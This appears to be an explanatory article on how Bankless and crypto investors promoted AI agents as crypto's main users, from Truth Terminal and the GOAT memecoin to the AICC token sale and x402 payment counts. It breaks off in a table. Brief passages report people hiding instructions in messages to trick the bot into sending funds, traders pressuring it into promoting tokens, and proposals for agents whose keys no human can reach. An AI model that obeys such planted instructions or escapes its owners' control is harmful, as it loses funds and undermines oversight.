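# How Bankless and crypto venture investors promoted AI agents as crypto's killer app

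## Truth Terminal and the memecoin that started the enthusiasm

Bankless is an American podcast and newsletter about cryptocurrency, run by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. Its name reflects the hosts' advice to keep one's money in crypto and do without a bank. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Its crypto arm, a16z crypto, has run separate funds since 2018 and buys shares in crypto companies and tokens from crypto projects. From October 2024, the Bankless hosts, people at a16z and other crypto investors argued that AI agents would become the main users of cryptocurrency, and they stood to gain if other people believed them. An AI agent, in this sense, is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, buying or trading, rather than only answering questions. If the investors were right, crypto would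 at last have its killer app, the one use that makes a technology worth adopting.

Their argument starts with how a crypto wallet works. A wallet consists of a private key, which is a long secret number, and the software that uses it. The key belongs to a public address, to which anyone can send funds. To spend the funds, the software uses the key to compute a digital signature on a payment instruction. The computers that run the blockchain, a shared public ledger, then check that the signature fits the address and that the funds are there and have not already been spent. They do not check who is paying, and they cannot distinguish a signature produced by a person from one produced by a program. People in crypto call such a system permissionless because any person or program can use it without approval or an identity check. A bank has to identify its customers before it opens an account,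 so a chatbot, which has no identity documents, cannot open one.

A program can hold money once somebody gives it a key. Anyone else who has a copy of the key, or who controls the computer where it is stored, can spend the same money, though the promoters emphasized this less. Whether an AI "has" funds therefore depends on who else can access the key.

### The bot, the grant and the coin

The enthusiasm began with an art project. Andy Ayrey, a web designer in rural New Zealand, spent early 2024 running endless conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic. He published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one, the copies made up a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web, and Ayrey wrote a paper on it with Claude's help. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong,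 he then took Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and alter, and trained it further on the paper and about 500 of the strangest transcripts. He named the result Truth Terminal.

Ayrey had meant to make a copy of himself. In *Slop World*, a March 2025 issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires, Solana reports Ayrey's explanation that a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests, which produced a crude, attention-seeking, teenage version of him. On 17 June 2024, Ayrey connected the model to an account on X. It wrote inside a simulated command line, and one of the available commands published a post.

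Andreessen came across the account when it had a few dozen followers. On 8 July he posted "FREE Truth Terminal" and began asking the bot what it would do with some money. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes the replies, which asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and pitched a future token. On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant. Crypto was part of the story from the start. International Business Times used the movement's own word, "permissionless", in the headline of *Permissionless Funding*, and reported that an employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase had offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet.

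For the next three months, the account posted jokes and goatse preaching, and mentioned plans for a token only once. Late on 10 October, it announced an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user replied with a link to a new token of that name, ticker GOAT. Somebody had made it on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain in a few clicks. GOAT was a memecoin, a crypto token with no use or income behind it, whose price depends on attention. Two hours after the link appeared, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later it posted that it did.

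GOAT had started with a market value of about $4,000. By the following Monday, 14 October, it had passed $150 million, and by Tuesday $225 million, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Market value is the latest trade price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. There are about a billion GOAT, so a handful of eager buyers could add millions to its market value, but nobody could have sold the whole supply for that amount.

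### What Andreessen and Horowitz concluded

On 22 October 2024, a16z's two founders released a podcast episode about the affair, *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024). Andreessen said that he was constantly on the verge of laughing. He described GOAT as a coin with "no underlying value" that had gone from nothing to $300 million in four days solely through an AI bot's marketing. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) contains a fuller text of the conversation, translated into Chinese and back into English. In it, Andreessen denies that he or the firm has any connection to the coin, and concedes that paying the bot in practice meant sending money to Ayrey.

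He still drew a serious conclusion from the episode, which The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* quotes him as calling "maybe the first example of a convergence point between AI and crypto". He reasoned, roughly, that existing payment systems assume a human at each end. If machines could pay one another, a bot could buy training data, hire actors and designers for a film, or collect money to treat a disease. Another bot might study electricity demand, work out that solar panels in part of North Carolina would pay for themselves, and raise the funds from strangers online. Horowitz added that very small payments would also become practical.

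Much of the conversation was about American regulation. Horowitz separated memecoins from tokens that buy something, such as ether, which pays for running programs on the Ethereum network. He complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, prosecuted issuers of useful tokens and left memecoins alone, although memecoins suited scammers best. In this account, GOAT was a silly but legal preview of serious versions that would need a change in the law.

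That change would have been worth a lot to a16z, which had $44 billion under management and large holdings in crypto. In the small print on its page for the episode, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the firm warns that with any token investment it acts "in its own financial interest", which may differ from that of other holders. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, whose model Ayrey had used, as he mentioned on air. These interests don't make the argument about machine payments wrong, but GOAT gave it very little support, because no machine in the story paid another machine.

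The nearest thing was a purchase that Andreessen described with some delight. He said that after the grant arrived, the bot negotiated with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 to build it an image generator. But Ayrey ran the bot and, as the next part of the story shows, controlled its money, so he was on both sides of the deal.

GOAT's market value rose 75% in the 24 hours after the episode's release, to $725 million, and The Defiant suggested that Andreessen's remarks might have caused the jump. Adams and Hoffman also discussed the coin on Bankless. According to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*, the price peaked at $1.36 a token on 17 November, which put the coin's market value at about $1.3 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that it had fallen to $510 million by 19 December. Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, gives a market value of $19.5 million on 25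 September 2026, more than 98% below the peak.

### Did an AI make itself a millionaire?

According to the story that spread on social media, Andreessen funded an AI, the AI launched a coin, and the coin made the AI rich. Protos called it fake news within days, but a16z's subtitle for the podcast, "The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire", did little to correct it.

A human developer, still unidentified, created GOAT. This is not seriously disputed. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had created it, and Horowitz and Andreessen credit "an anonymous developer". They also write that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, "eventually leading to" GOAT. This overstates the grant's role, because the bot had posted about a token before any money arrived, the grant paid for no part of GOAT, and Truth Terminal had no software for issuing a coin. Ayrey told reporters that he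 was "not a crypto person at all" (Blockworks, *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*). But the philosopher Seth Lazar noticed that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something of the kind, though Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, still accepts that somebody else made the coin.

The bot's one indisputable contribution is the name. It posted "Goatseus Maximus" an hour before the link to the token appeared.

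Ayrey held the keys. The bitcoin went to his wallet, according to the LessWrong reconstruction. Andreessen remembered it a little differently and said on the podcast that Ayrey had given the bot a wallet and access to it. Lazar's account fits the later events better. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its funds, by hiding instructions in messages to it, and Lazar thought this pointless because Truth Terminal could act only through Ayrey. Protos went further: Ayrey owned the assets, carried the legal duties that come with promoting them, altered the bot's code as he liked and could shut it down at any moment. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts, but it does so with the help of human custodians. (Proposals for chatbots that no person controls came from other people.)

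Accounts differ on who approved the posts. Squiffs described the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", and Horowitz and Andreessen wrote that it generated its content independently. According to Lazar, the bot could post what it liked, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which messages it replied to. Ayrey described something closer to editing. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and he told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". He also told Pirate Wires that he stopped the bot from tweeting some material.

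Accounts of how the bot came to endorse GOAT differ. The Information reported that it began promoting the coin without prompting from Ayrey. Timestamps on LessWrong show that Ayrey asked it about the coin twelve minutes before the endorsement, and Squiffs adds that people who had already bought GOAT were coaxing the bot to talk about it. The timestamped account deserves more trust. Still, Ayrey was not simply writing the posts himself. After the traders arrived, he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches" were promoting coins, meaning that every continuation the model offered him was an advertisement. He could choose among the continuations, but the flood of messages from traders had already determined their content.

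The bot's money came from people, not from any trading or investing of its own. Andreessen gave the first $50,000. Nearly all the rest was tokens that traders sent to the bot's published address, hoping it would mention the tokens and raise the price of those they had kept. Lazar counted about 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet, which passed $1 million in value on 20 October, when the price reached $0.52. At the September 2026 price, the same tokens would fetch less than $38,000, below the value of Andreessen's gift, though the wallet had by then received other coins too. One was Fartcoin, which was also inspired by the bot's posts and reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth over $800,000 when Lazar wrote.

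### What moved the price

Even with those corrections, a language model with a public account still produced a name and a style of joke that led strangers to spend real money, and no human marketing department had planned it. The LessWrong piece presents this as a demonstration that AI can manipulate markets, and cites a second coin, Russell, which gained 30% within hours of a brief endorsement by the bot. Lazar read the affair as an early sign of an economy in which people and unpredictable software influence each other's behavior. Ayrey was less sure how to interpret it, and asked Agnew whether "the agent" was in the model, in the ideas it spread, or in the account that Ayrey himself steered.

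But anyone who commands attention can move a memecoin's price by endorsing it, as Elon Musk has done with Dogecoin, because the price depends on attention. Some details suggest that GOAT's buyers were paying for a story about AI more than for anything the AI did. The price plunged at one point because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human had written the posts, although language models make spelling mistakes too. Soon afterwards Trevor McFedries, who had co-created the virtual influencer Lil Miquela, launched a bot named Flavia with a token attached. The token reached $68 million within 24 hours, when Flavia had posted only twice, so it is hard to credit the agent's abilities for the rise.

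Traders also influenced the bot. Truth Terminal once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave, and Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its interactions with crypto accounts. Even if nobody scripts its words, an agent that strangers can talk into advertising their investments has little of the autonomy that matters for holding money.

Crypto's permissionless design mattered because it let anyone issue GOAT and send it to the bot's address. People did both, and no software in the case earned, kept or spent money under its own control, so GOAT could not show whether such software would need crypto or would manage just as well with a card in its owner's name. Investors still concluded that it would need crypto. Qiao Wang of Alliance DAO, which backs crypto start-ups, wrote that AI people in San Francisco who had dismissed crypto were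 taking it seriously again because of Truth Terminal. They were asking how autonomous agents would make payments, and the answer, as Wang put it, was "well they gotta use crypto".

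## The Bankless episodes and the token their hosts bought into

Within three weeks of GOAT's launch, Bankless was airing the argument that AI agents would have to use crypto. By the end of 2024 it was covering agents regularly and had a weekly program about them. The guests had invested in the idea or were building businesses on it, and in January 2025 the two hosts bought into a token that one of those guests had launched.

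### The guests and their evidence

Matt Stephenson, a research partner at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, appeared on Bankless on 30 October 2024. That month he and a colleague, Ally Zach, had put their case to investors in Pantera's newsletter. *Crypto: Picks and Shovels For The AI Gold Rush* compared crypto to the tools that merchants sold to gold miners, who needed them whether or not they struck gold. Stephenson and Zach expected AI models to become so good that most customers could no longer tell them apart, which would make the models cheap. Adam Smith had observed that water is essential but cheap because it is plentiful, while diamonds are of little use but expensive because they are scarce. Stephenson and Zach suggested that AI might become plentiful and cheap like water, while crypto stayed scarce.

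Stephenson wrote that agents "can't have bank accounts, but can transact with wallets". He added that they would make crypto easier for people to use and would strike deals with one another through smart contracts, blockchain programs that move funds by fixed rules. His main evidence was that bots appeared to account for more than $2 trillion a month of activity in stablecoins, crypto tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth a dollar. He expected the sum to grow as the bots improved, and named the blockchains Solana, Ethereum, Near and Arbitrum as likely winners. He disclosed investments in an AI start-up, Sentient, and "other undisclosed positions", and the newsletter closed with an advertisement for a new Pantera fund that aimed to raise $1 billion.

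According to *The AI Agent & Memecoin Thesis* (2024), Bankless' written summary of the episode, Stephenson also thought that agents would weigh the risks of censorship, an unstable platform and a currency losing its value, and that blockchains do well on all three. Bankless went on to describe Truth Terminal as able to manage its own resources, although Ayrey held the keys.

Ejaaz Ahamadeen, a former Coinbase product manager who ran a fund for projects combining crypto with AI, followed on 14 November. In *How Crypto AI Agents Will Take Over the World* (2024), Bankless' summary of the episode, he predicts that the use of crypto will increase a hundredfold as agents manage investments and trade without human help. The main example is GOAT, which had little bearing on how agents would pay for things. Ahamadeen warned that many tokens in the field were memecoins and that not everything was worth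 buying, but he expected investment opportunities to grow significantly over the next six to nine months.

He then joined Adams and Hoffman in a weekly review of AI news, the AI Rollup. The show's notes for the 12 December edition, Bankless' *The Wild World of AI Agents* (2024), called Truth Terminal "The Bitcoin of AI Agents" and compared a project named Eliza to Ethereum. Eliza was free software for building agents from ai16z, a DAO (a group that pools funds and votes through tokens on a blockchain). The programmer Shaw Walters had founded ai16z in October and named it in imitation of a16z. An AI agent named Marc AIndreessen was supposed to choose its investments.

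Some of the evidence in those notes was respectable. Programmers had bookmarked and copied Eliza more than any other project on the code-sharing site GitHub that month, and an album by an agent called Zerebro had drawn more than 100,000 streams on Spotify within days. But Bankless also counted ai16z's market value of nearly $1 billion as a success in itself. It listed autonomous transactions among Truth Terminal's planned upgrades, so the best-known agent with money could not yet spend any by itself. Bankless asked what safeguards would keep agents' behavior ethical but did not answer the question.

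Eight days later its own newsletter was more skeptical. In *Why AI Agents Matter*, Jun (2024) conceded that much of the talk was probably "designed more to pump bags than to predict the future", that is, to raise the price of tokens the speakers already owned. Jun still thought something real lay behind it, because agents built on language models can adapt, whereas older bots follow fixed scripts.

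### Luna's dollar

The most detailed evidence came on 24 December from Jansen Teng, co-founder of Virtuals, a platform where people create agents and issue a token for each one. Adams and Ahamadeen hosted. In its show notes, Bankless (2024) credited Virtuals with more than 11,000 agents and $35 million in fees. In the translated version of the conversation in ChainCatcher's *Dialogue Virtuals Co-founder* (2025), Teng talks at length about Luna, an AI influencer. Luna's developers had given it the goal of reaching 100,000 followers on X, a wallet, and a list of things it could do, such as posting, paying and trading. Luna tipped people who replied to it. It also offered $500 for artwork of itself. Seven people around the world painted graffiti, and Luna gained about 200 followers, at roughly $2.50 each.

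Luna also bought an image from another agent for $1, which Teng thought was very likely the first sale between two agents. One program did pay another here, which had not happened in the story of GOAT. But Virtuals had restricted Luna's ability to make pictures so that the agent would have to buy them. The sale showed that agents could pay each other, but not whether they would have any reason to do so outside a demonstration.

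Adams was impressed. In ChainCatcher's version, he says that crypto turns an AI agent into an economic actor because a wallet lets it pay people to do things, rather than only post messages to them. He also says that an agent had sent Bankless $500 as thanks for a mention on the show. Adams thought such tips could become a new source of income for shows like his, and wondered whether accepting one meant he was working for the agent. In this version, he does not ask whether a show should take money from the subjects it covers.

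Later in the conversation, Teng said that some agents had earned millions, but each could spend freely only from a wallet of about $5,000 to $10,000, because Virtuals was nervous about letting them manage more. The agents could pay each other without approval, but the developers could step in to approve payments to humans. Teng said that almost no bank would let an agent use its payment network, but Virtuals also kept most of the agents' money out of their reach.

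The $35 million was also less impressive than it sounded, because Virtuals earned most of its income from a tax on trades. The figure mainly measured how eagerly people were trading agents' tokens, rather than what the agents earned by working. Anyone who wanted Luna's token had to buy Virtuals' own token first, so demand for Luna's token raised demand for Virtuals' token too. Adams asked where the value would end up, and Teng answered that in crypto it follows attention.

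### The argument from agents' autonomy

The guests differed in emphasis, but their case for buying crypto because of AI agents comes down to four steps:

1. Agents will act for themselves, so they will need money and other resources of their own.
2. Banks will not serve them.
3. Blockchains will, because they are permissionless.
4. So whoever owns blockchain infrastructure and tokens will gain.

Whether agents need their own money depends on whom they work for. Stephenson preferred the economist's definition, in which an agent is "one who acts on your behalf", and wrote that agents would trade within limits set by "their human principals". Such an agent can spend its principal's money, much as an employee uses a company card. People had chosen Luna's goal and capped her spending, though she looked more independent. Supporters can reply that owners will loosen the limits as agents improve,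 and that thousands of small purchases are awkward to make through an owner's personal account. That seems right, but it is a reason to give the agent a separate budget, which the owner can keep in an ordinary bank account.

The claim about banks is true in a narrow sense. A program cannot open an account, but its owner can, and could let the program make payments from it. Stephenson made the claim in a single sentence, and Teng asserted it from general knowledge of the industry. It holds best for an agent that has no owner, or whose owner wants to stay hidden or cannot get a bank account either. The whole argument depends on how many agents will be like that, and none of the guests gave an estimate.

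The claim that blockchains will accept agents is the best-supported step in the argument, and Stephenson's $2 trillion figure fits it well. But the figure is poor evidence that software needs its own funds, because trading bots typically move their owners' money and a transfer total counts the same dollar each time it moves. An agent with access to a blockchain also still depends on other services and equipment. Luna and Truth Terminal both needed accounts on X and computers that somebody else paid for.

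Even if agents do use blockchains, token holders may not profit. An agent that pays in stablecoins needs only enough of a blockchain's own token to cover fees, and those fees stay high only while room for transactions, or blockspace, is scarce. Mason Nystrom, a junior partner at Pantera, doubted that it would be. In the same newsletter as Stephenson, he described "the continued commoditization of blockspace" and expected applications to capture most of the value, though he thought a few tokens, such as ether, could still gain as reserve assets. Stephenson had argued that AI models would become cheap once they were plentiful and hard to tell apart, and much the same could happen to blockchains. In any case, agents' use of blockchains is not a reason to buy the token of one particular agent or fund, which many listeners could do next.

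### Aiccelerate

In January 2025 Ahamadeen launched his own fund, Aiccelerate, with Markus Jun and a developer who goes by Ropirito. It was a DAO that would invest in crypto and AI projects and build agents itself. Its premise, according to Solana Compass' *aiccelerate.org*, was that agents would become "the dominant consumers and power users of every blockchain". Its advisers came largely from the same circle as the Bankless episodes. *AICC drops over 75% in 3 days* (Wenser, 2025) lists Walters and Teng (known online as EtherMage) as advisers to developers, and Adams and Hoffman as advisers on outreach.

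Aiccelerate sold its token, AICC, to invited buyers before anyone else could trade it. The sale raised 943 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $175,000. Founders and advisers supplied about $75,000 of that, and other insiders supplied the rest, paying up to 2 SOL each. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bankless hosts slammed for dumping tokens*, Adams and Hoffman each paid 5 SOL (about $950) for 9 million AICC. Bankless Ventures, the brand's investment fund, paid 2 SOL (about $380) for 3.64 million. All three paid about a hundredth of a cent per token.

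Public trading began on 10 January, US time, and the price soon passed 20 cents. At 22 cents, each host's $950 had become $1.98 million on paper. AICC's market value peaked above the roughly $150 million given in many reports, which was its value when journalists first wrote about it. CoinGecko's *Aiccelerate AICC Price* lists a high of $0.2515, or about $277 million for 1.1 billion tokens, while Wenser puts the peak at more than $400 million.

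The insiders could sell immediately because Aiccelerate had set no vesting period, a time during which insiders can't sell their tokens. In *AICC Presale Gives $150K of Tokens to "InsiderJudas"* (2025), the data firm Arkham described their dilemma as a choice between selling and looking like crooks, or holding on and watching others sell first. One buyer, insiderJudas, had put in $93.50 and started selling tokens worth $150,000. Wenser reports that 62 of 239 holders had sold, and that the five most profitable addresses had made more than $1.31 million from a combined stake of 4.5 SOL, less than $900.

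Bankless Ventures was among the sellers. On launch day it sold 300,000 AICC, which had cost it about $31, for 344 SOL (about $65,300).

Accounts differ on what share of its tokens the fund sold. Coinlive's repost of an early story from the news site The Block gives 10%, and Aranovich and Tikta repeat that figure in *AInsider Sales*. Adams later said 8%, which matches the token counts, since 300,000 is 8.2% of 3.64 million. The 10% was probably an early estimate or a round number. Some articles, including Wenser's, give both figures.

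### The founders' reply

Hoffman called the sale "an impulsive mistake" and said the fund had bought the tokens back and was discussing a vesting schedule for itself. ChainCatcher's *Bankless responds again to the AICC incident* (2025) summarizes a longer statement that Adams made afterward. Adams said he and Hoffman had never sold their personal tokens and had not known about the fund's sale. He said Ben Lakoff, the partner in charge of the investment, had made the sale as an ordinary trade without knowing the background. Adams also partly blamed Aiccelerate for not imposing a vesting schedule. Ahamadeen said he was disgusted to learn of the sale.

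Public blockchain records support much of this. Protos' *Bankless on defensive after dumping Solana AI coin on day one* reports that Adams's tokens had not moved, that Hoffman's had gone to another address and stayed there, and that the fund held slightly more AICC than it started with. Aranovich and Tikta wrote that critics were angry with the hosts for selling their tokens, but the records show no such sale. The records cannot show what Adams and Hoffman knew. The buyback also did not help the people who had paid the fund about 22 cents a token, since the price had fallen to 7 cents by the time Protos wrote.

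The hosts' interest went beyond one sale by their fund. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that tracks crypto scandals, reports that Bankless shows had promoted AICC, and its advisers on outreach owned 18 million tokens between them. Bankless did disclose interests in general terms. It linked to a page of investment disclosures under its episodes and told newsletter readers that the team held crypto. Its sponsors also had a stake in the subject. Bankless thanked the exchanges Kraken and Uniswap and the blockchain Mantle in its notes to the Stephenson episode. Arbitrum, which Stephenson had picked as a likely winner, sponsored the episode with Teng.

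The hosts' stake in the token doesn't affect whether banks will serve agents. It may even be a sign that they were sincere, since people tend to invest in what they already believe. The stake matters more where listeners had to rely on the hosts' judgment, for instance about which projects deserved an hour of airtime or whether a rising price meant anything. Bankless cited ai16z's market value as proof of progress, but its own coverage could push that value up.

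It would take years to find out whether agents would become the main users of blockchains, but AICC's insiders could make a fortune within hours if enough other people believed they would. A vesting schedule would have tied the insiders' profits a little more closely to whether the project worked.

### What became of AICC and ai16z

Aiccelerate promised vesting for its core team and later developed a research agent and AlphaPulseAI, a tool that gathers market data and news for crypto traders. The token did not recover, and fell to a low of $0.00004058 on 6 June 2026, according to CoinGecko. In September 2026 its price was about 66% above that low, and about $4 of it traded each day. At that price, 9 million AICC were worth about $600, less than Adams and Hoffman had each paid. By August 2025, Ahamadeen had moved on to co-hosting a podcast about AI in general, whose notes still linked to Bankless's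 disclosures.

The fall of ai16z was larger. Its token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, valuing the project at more than $2.6 billion, and had lost 92% by March. In between, a16z demanded a name change, and the project became ElizaOS. In April 2026 a holder, Gorka Pikabea, filed a class action, which ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarizes. Pikabea alleged that ai16z had falsely advertised its agent as autonomous, and cited a Protos report from 30 October 2024 that humans were operating it. Bankless released its episode with Stephenson the same day as that report, and the AI Rollup praised the project six weeks later. The complaint also alleges that in a later exchange of old tokens for new ones, existing holders received only 60% of the new supply and insiders received the rest.

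No court ruled on these claims. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters called the suit ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight it, and settled by handing over what remained of the treasury. By then, in August 2026, all the tokens together were worth about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. Walters said he would keep working on open-source agents but would never let a token "come close to Eliza again."

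## The investors' essays and what agents now pay in crypto

The crypto venture firm Placeholder made the case for giving agents crypto wallets in its essay *AI Belongs Onchain* (2023), a year before GOAT. It predicted that new kinds of wallet would let agents make payments, and suggested experimenting with agents owned by a DAO. It also proposed letting agents spend from a user's wallet with the user's permission. An agent with its own money could in principle keep running without its maker, while an agent that spends its user's money is more like an assistant. Over the next three years, investors wrote less about independent agents and more about assistants.

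### From agents with money to agents with permission

In January 2025, contributors to a16z crypto's *The AI x crypto special edition* still favored independent agents. The investment partner Carra Wu complained that AIs could not yet take part in markets in a way that was "verifiably autonomous (read: not human-controlled)". Wu expected agents to hold their own keys and tokens, and thought they might help run energy networks or even own a blockchain. Four other contributors proposed a chatbot that they thought could become "the first truly autonomous billion-dollar entity". It would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer. Its keys would stay inside, where only its own software could use them, so nobody else could spend what it earned from its followers. Truth Terminal never had this kind of control because Ayrey held its keys.

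Four months later, a16z's financial technology team described a tamer kind of agent, one that books a group holiday or restocks a warehouse on instruction. In *How Will My Agent Pay for Things?*, da Costa, Strange and colleagues (2025) asked which person or business an agent acts for, what the agent may buy and for how much, how a merchant can spot an impostor, and who bears the cost when a customer reverses a payment. They mentioned stablecoins only near the end, saying they "could be well-suited" to small payments between machines.

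a16z crypto moved the same way in June 2025. In a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*, Sam Broner, another partner, wrote that every agent needs a portable "passport", so that others can find out how to pay it, what it can do and whom it works for. Wu now wrote about web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The share of the 10,000 most popular websites that barred AI crawlers had risen from about 9% to 37% in roughly a year. Wu suggested that crawlers pay for entry in crypto, while visitors who proved they were human would get in free. Such a crawler needs a budget, but it has no need of independence from the company that runs it.

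By April 2026, the passport had become part of a proposal called "know your agent" in a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*. The name copies "know your customer", the rule that banks must identify their customers. An agent would carry a credential that ties it to its principal, the person or firm it acts for, and states its permissions, limits and reputation. The issuer would sign the credential with a private key, so a shop could check that nobody had forged or altered it. The shop could then compare the purchase with the agent's limits, and would know whom to pursue if something went wrong. A blockchain would keep these records where any shop could read them. a16z crypto conceded that no widely adopted version existed, and expected merchants to keep blocking agents until one did.

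Hoffman also wrote on Bankless about agents that serve people. In March, Hoffman (2026) predicted that people would stop loading web pages because AI would fetch and display whatever they wanted. Advertisers would then have no reason to pay for free content, so publishers would charge agents fractions of a penny for it. Hoffman called the agents their users' "representatives and advocates" and imagined them throwing "quadrillions of pennies" (one quadrillion pennies is $10 trillion) across the internet.

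In July 2026 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, still expected agents to "hold funds and pay for things on their own" and to borrow money for their own projects, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots*. But most of the newer essays were about agents that answer to somebody, and such agents can use that person's bank account. The case for crypto therefore came to depend on whether it is a better way to pay.

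### How a program pays through x402

Most of the payments that investors cite go through x402, an open standard that Coinbase developed with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and launched in May 2025. It revives a forgotten part of the web's design. When a web server cannot deliver a page, it sends a numbered code, such as 404 for "not found". In 1997 engineers reserved the number 402 for "payment required", but browsers had no practical way to pay and the code lay idle. With x402, a purchase takes four steps:

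1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a data file or an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and the agent repeats its request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The server then delivers.

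The agent doesn't need an account with the seller or a person's approval for each purchase. A person can still set up the wallet and decide how much money to put in it.

### Is crypto a better way for agents to pay?

Armstrong summed up the argument by saying that agents "can't open a bank account, they can't wait three days for a wire". Other investors add that cards cost too much for tiny purchases and that no single company should own the payment network.

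The argument about bank accounts is weak for an assistant, which needs only a spending limit on its owner's account. "Know your agent" strengthens this objection, because an agent that can prove whom it works for can rely on that person's standing with a bank. Visa and Mastercard had launched payment products for agents by the time da Costa and colleagues wrote.

a16z crypto has a better argument about sellers. A payment processor that signs up a merchant takes on some of the merchant's risk, so it wants to know who the merchant is. Some businesses that sell to agents have no website or legal entity, only a server and a price per request. With stablecoins, a developer can start charging without signing a contract with anyone, which is a real advantage for small and experimental sellers. But the buyer then carries the risk that the processor would have refused, because a stablecoin transfer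 has no chargeback, the procedure by which card customers recover their money. Even so, chargebacks may not suit agents well. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* concedes that card networks wrote their dispute rules for human shoppers, and that nobody has a settled way to unwind a mistake among thousands of purchases an hour.

The argument about cost is the strongest, and a one-cent purchase illustrates it. A common card fee for small online merchants in the United States is 2.9% of the price plus 30 cents. For stablecoins, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimated the network fees on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, at $355,583 for 136.7 million x402 payments, or about 0.26 cents each. (A second method gave about 0.1 cents.)

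| | One purchase of 1 cent | 1,000 such purchases, each paid for separately | $10 paid once, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fee | 30.03 cents | about $300 | 59 cents |
| Network fee for USDC on Base | 0.26 cents | $2.60 | 0.26 cents |

For a single purchase, the card fee is thirty times the price. The stablecoin fee is about a quarter of the price, which is still high, but buyers have rarely noticed it because facilitators pay it for them. The largest facilitator began charging for its service only in January 2026.

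The last column suggests an objection. An agent that wants a thousand one-cent answers from one supplier can prepay $10 by card and have the supplier deduct a cent for each answer. This costs less than a thousand stablecoin transfers, and AI companies commonly sell model access this way. Stablecoins have a clear advantage when an agent buys once or twice from each of many sellers and wouldn't want to keep a balance with them all. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) gives the example of scraps of data from across the web, which sellers now tend to offer only by monthly subscription. Nobody yet knows how many such purchases agents will want to make.

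Armstrong's comparison with a three-day wire favors crypto, since few people would send a wire to buy data. Card networks approve purchases in seconds, at any hour and in most countries, although the seller may wait days for the money. A stablecoin payment reaches the seller almost at once, which matters most to sellers in countries with poor banking. To pay bills in the local currency, those sellers must still exchange the tokens, usually through a company that checks their identity.

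In *History Rhymes?*, the New York venture capital firm Union Square Ventures (USV) makes the case for an open network. It recalls that closed services such as AOL lost to the open web because far more people could experiment on the web. USV sees the large AI companies building closed services again, and hopes standards like x402 will let agents buy and sell outside them. It adds that it is "investing here". In *Cores and Seams*, arcove considers the opposite outcome, in which a few enormous platforms absorb most commerce and have "a limited need for neutral rails".

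x402 itself is open, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation now looks after it. Anyone may run a facilitator, and Ling and colleagues identified 30. Yet one of them handled 64% of the payments on Base, and nearly all the money moved in one company's stablecoin. Openness has so far given sellers the right to leave a dominant company more than it has prevented one.

### Counting the payments

Stock market investors took the idea seriously before agents were paying for much. In early 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario in which agents avoided card fees, and shares in Visa, Mastercard and American Express fell by as much as 5% in a day. *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist*, a March Bloomberg story on Yahoo! Finance, describes the episode and reports that the decline soon faded.

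Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported in October that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments by AI agents on Base. Adding other blockchains brings the total to over 165 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), but those payments were worth only a little over $50 million combined. About 87% were for ten cents or less.

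Three other studies tried to separate real purchases from the rest. Visa paid for one, carried it out with the data firm Artemis, and released it in July 2026. Ling and colleagues, who are academics in Hong Kong and mainland China, wrote the second. Hodge wrote the third, *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring and so has an interest in showing that these payments need it.

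| Study | Period and blockchains | Payments | Value before filtering | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million, after filtering | — | $15.0 million |
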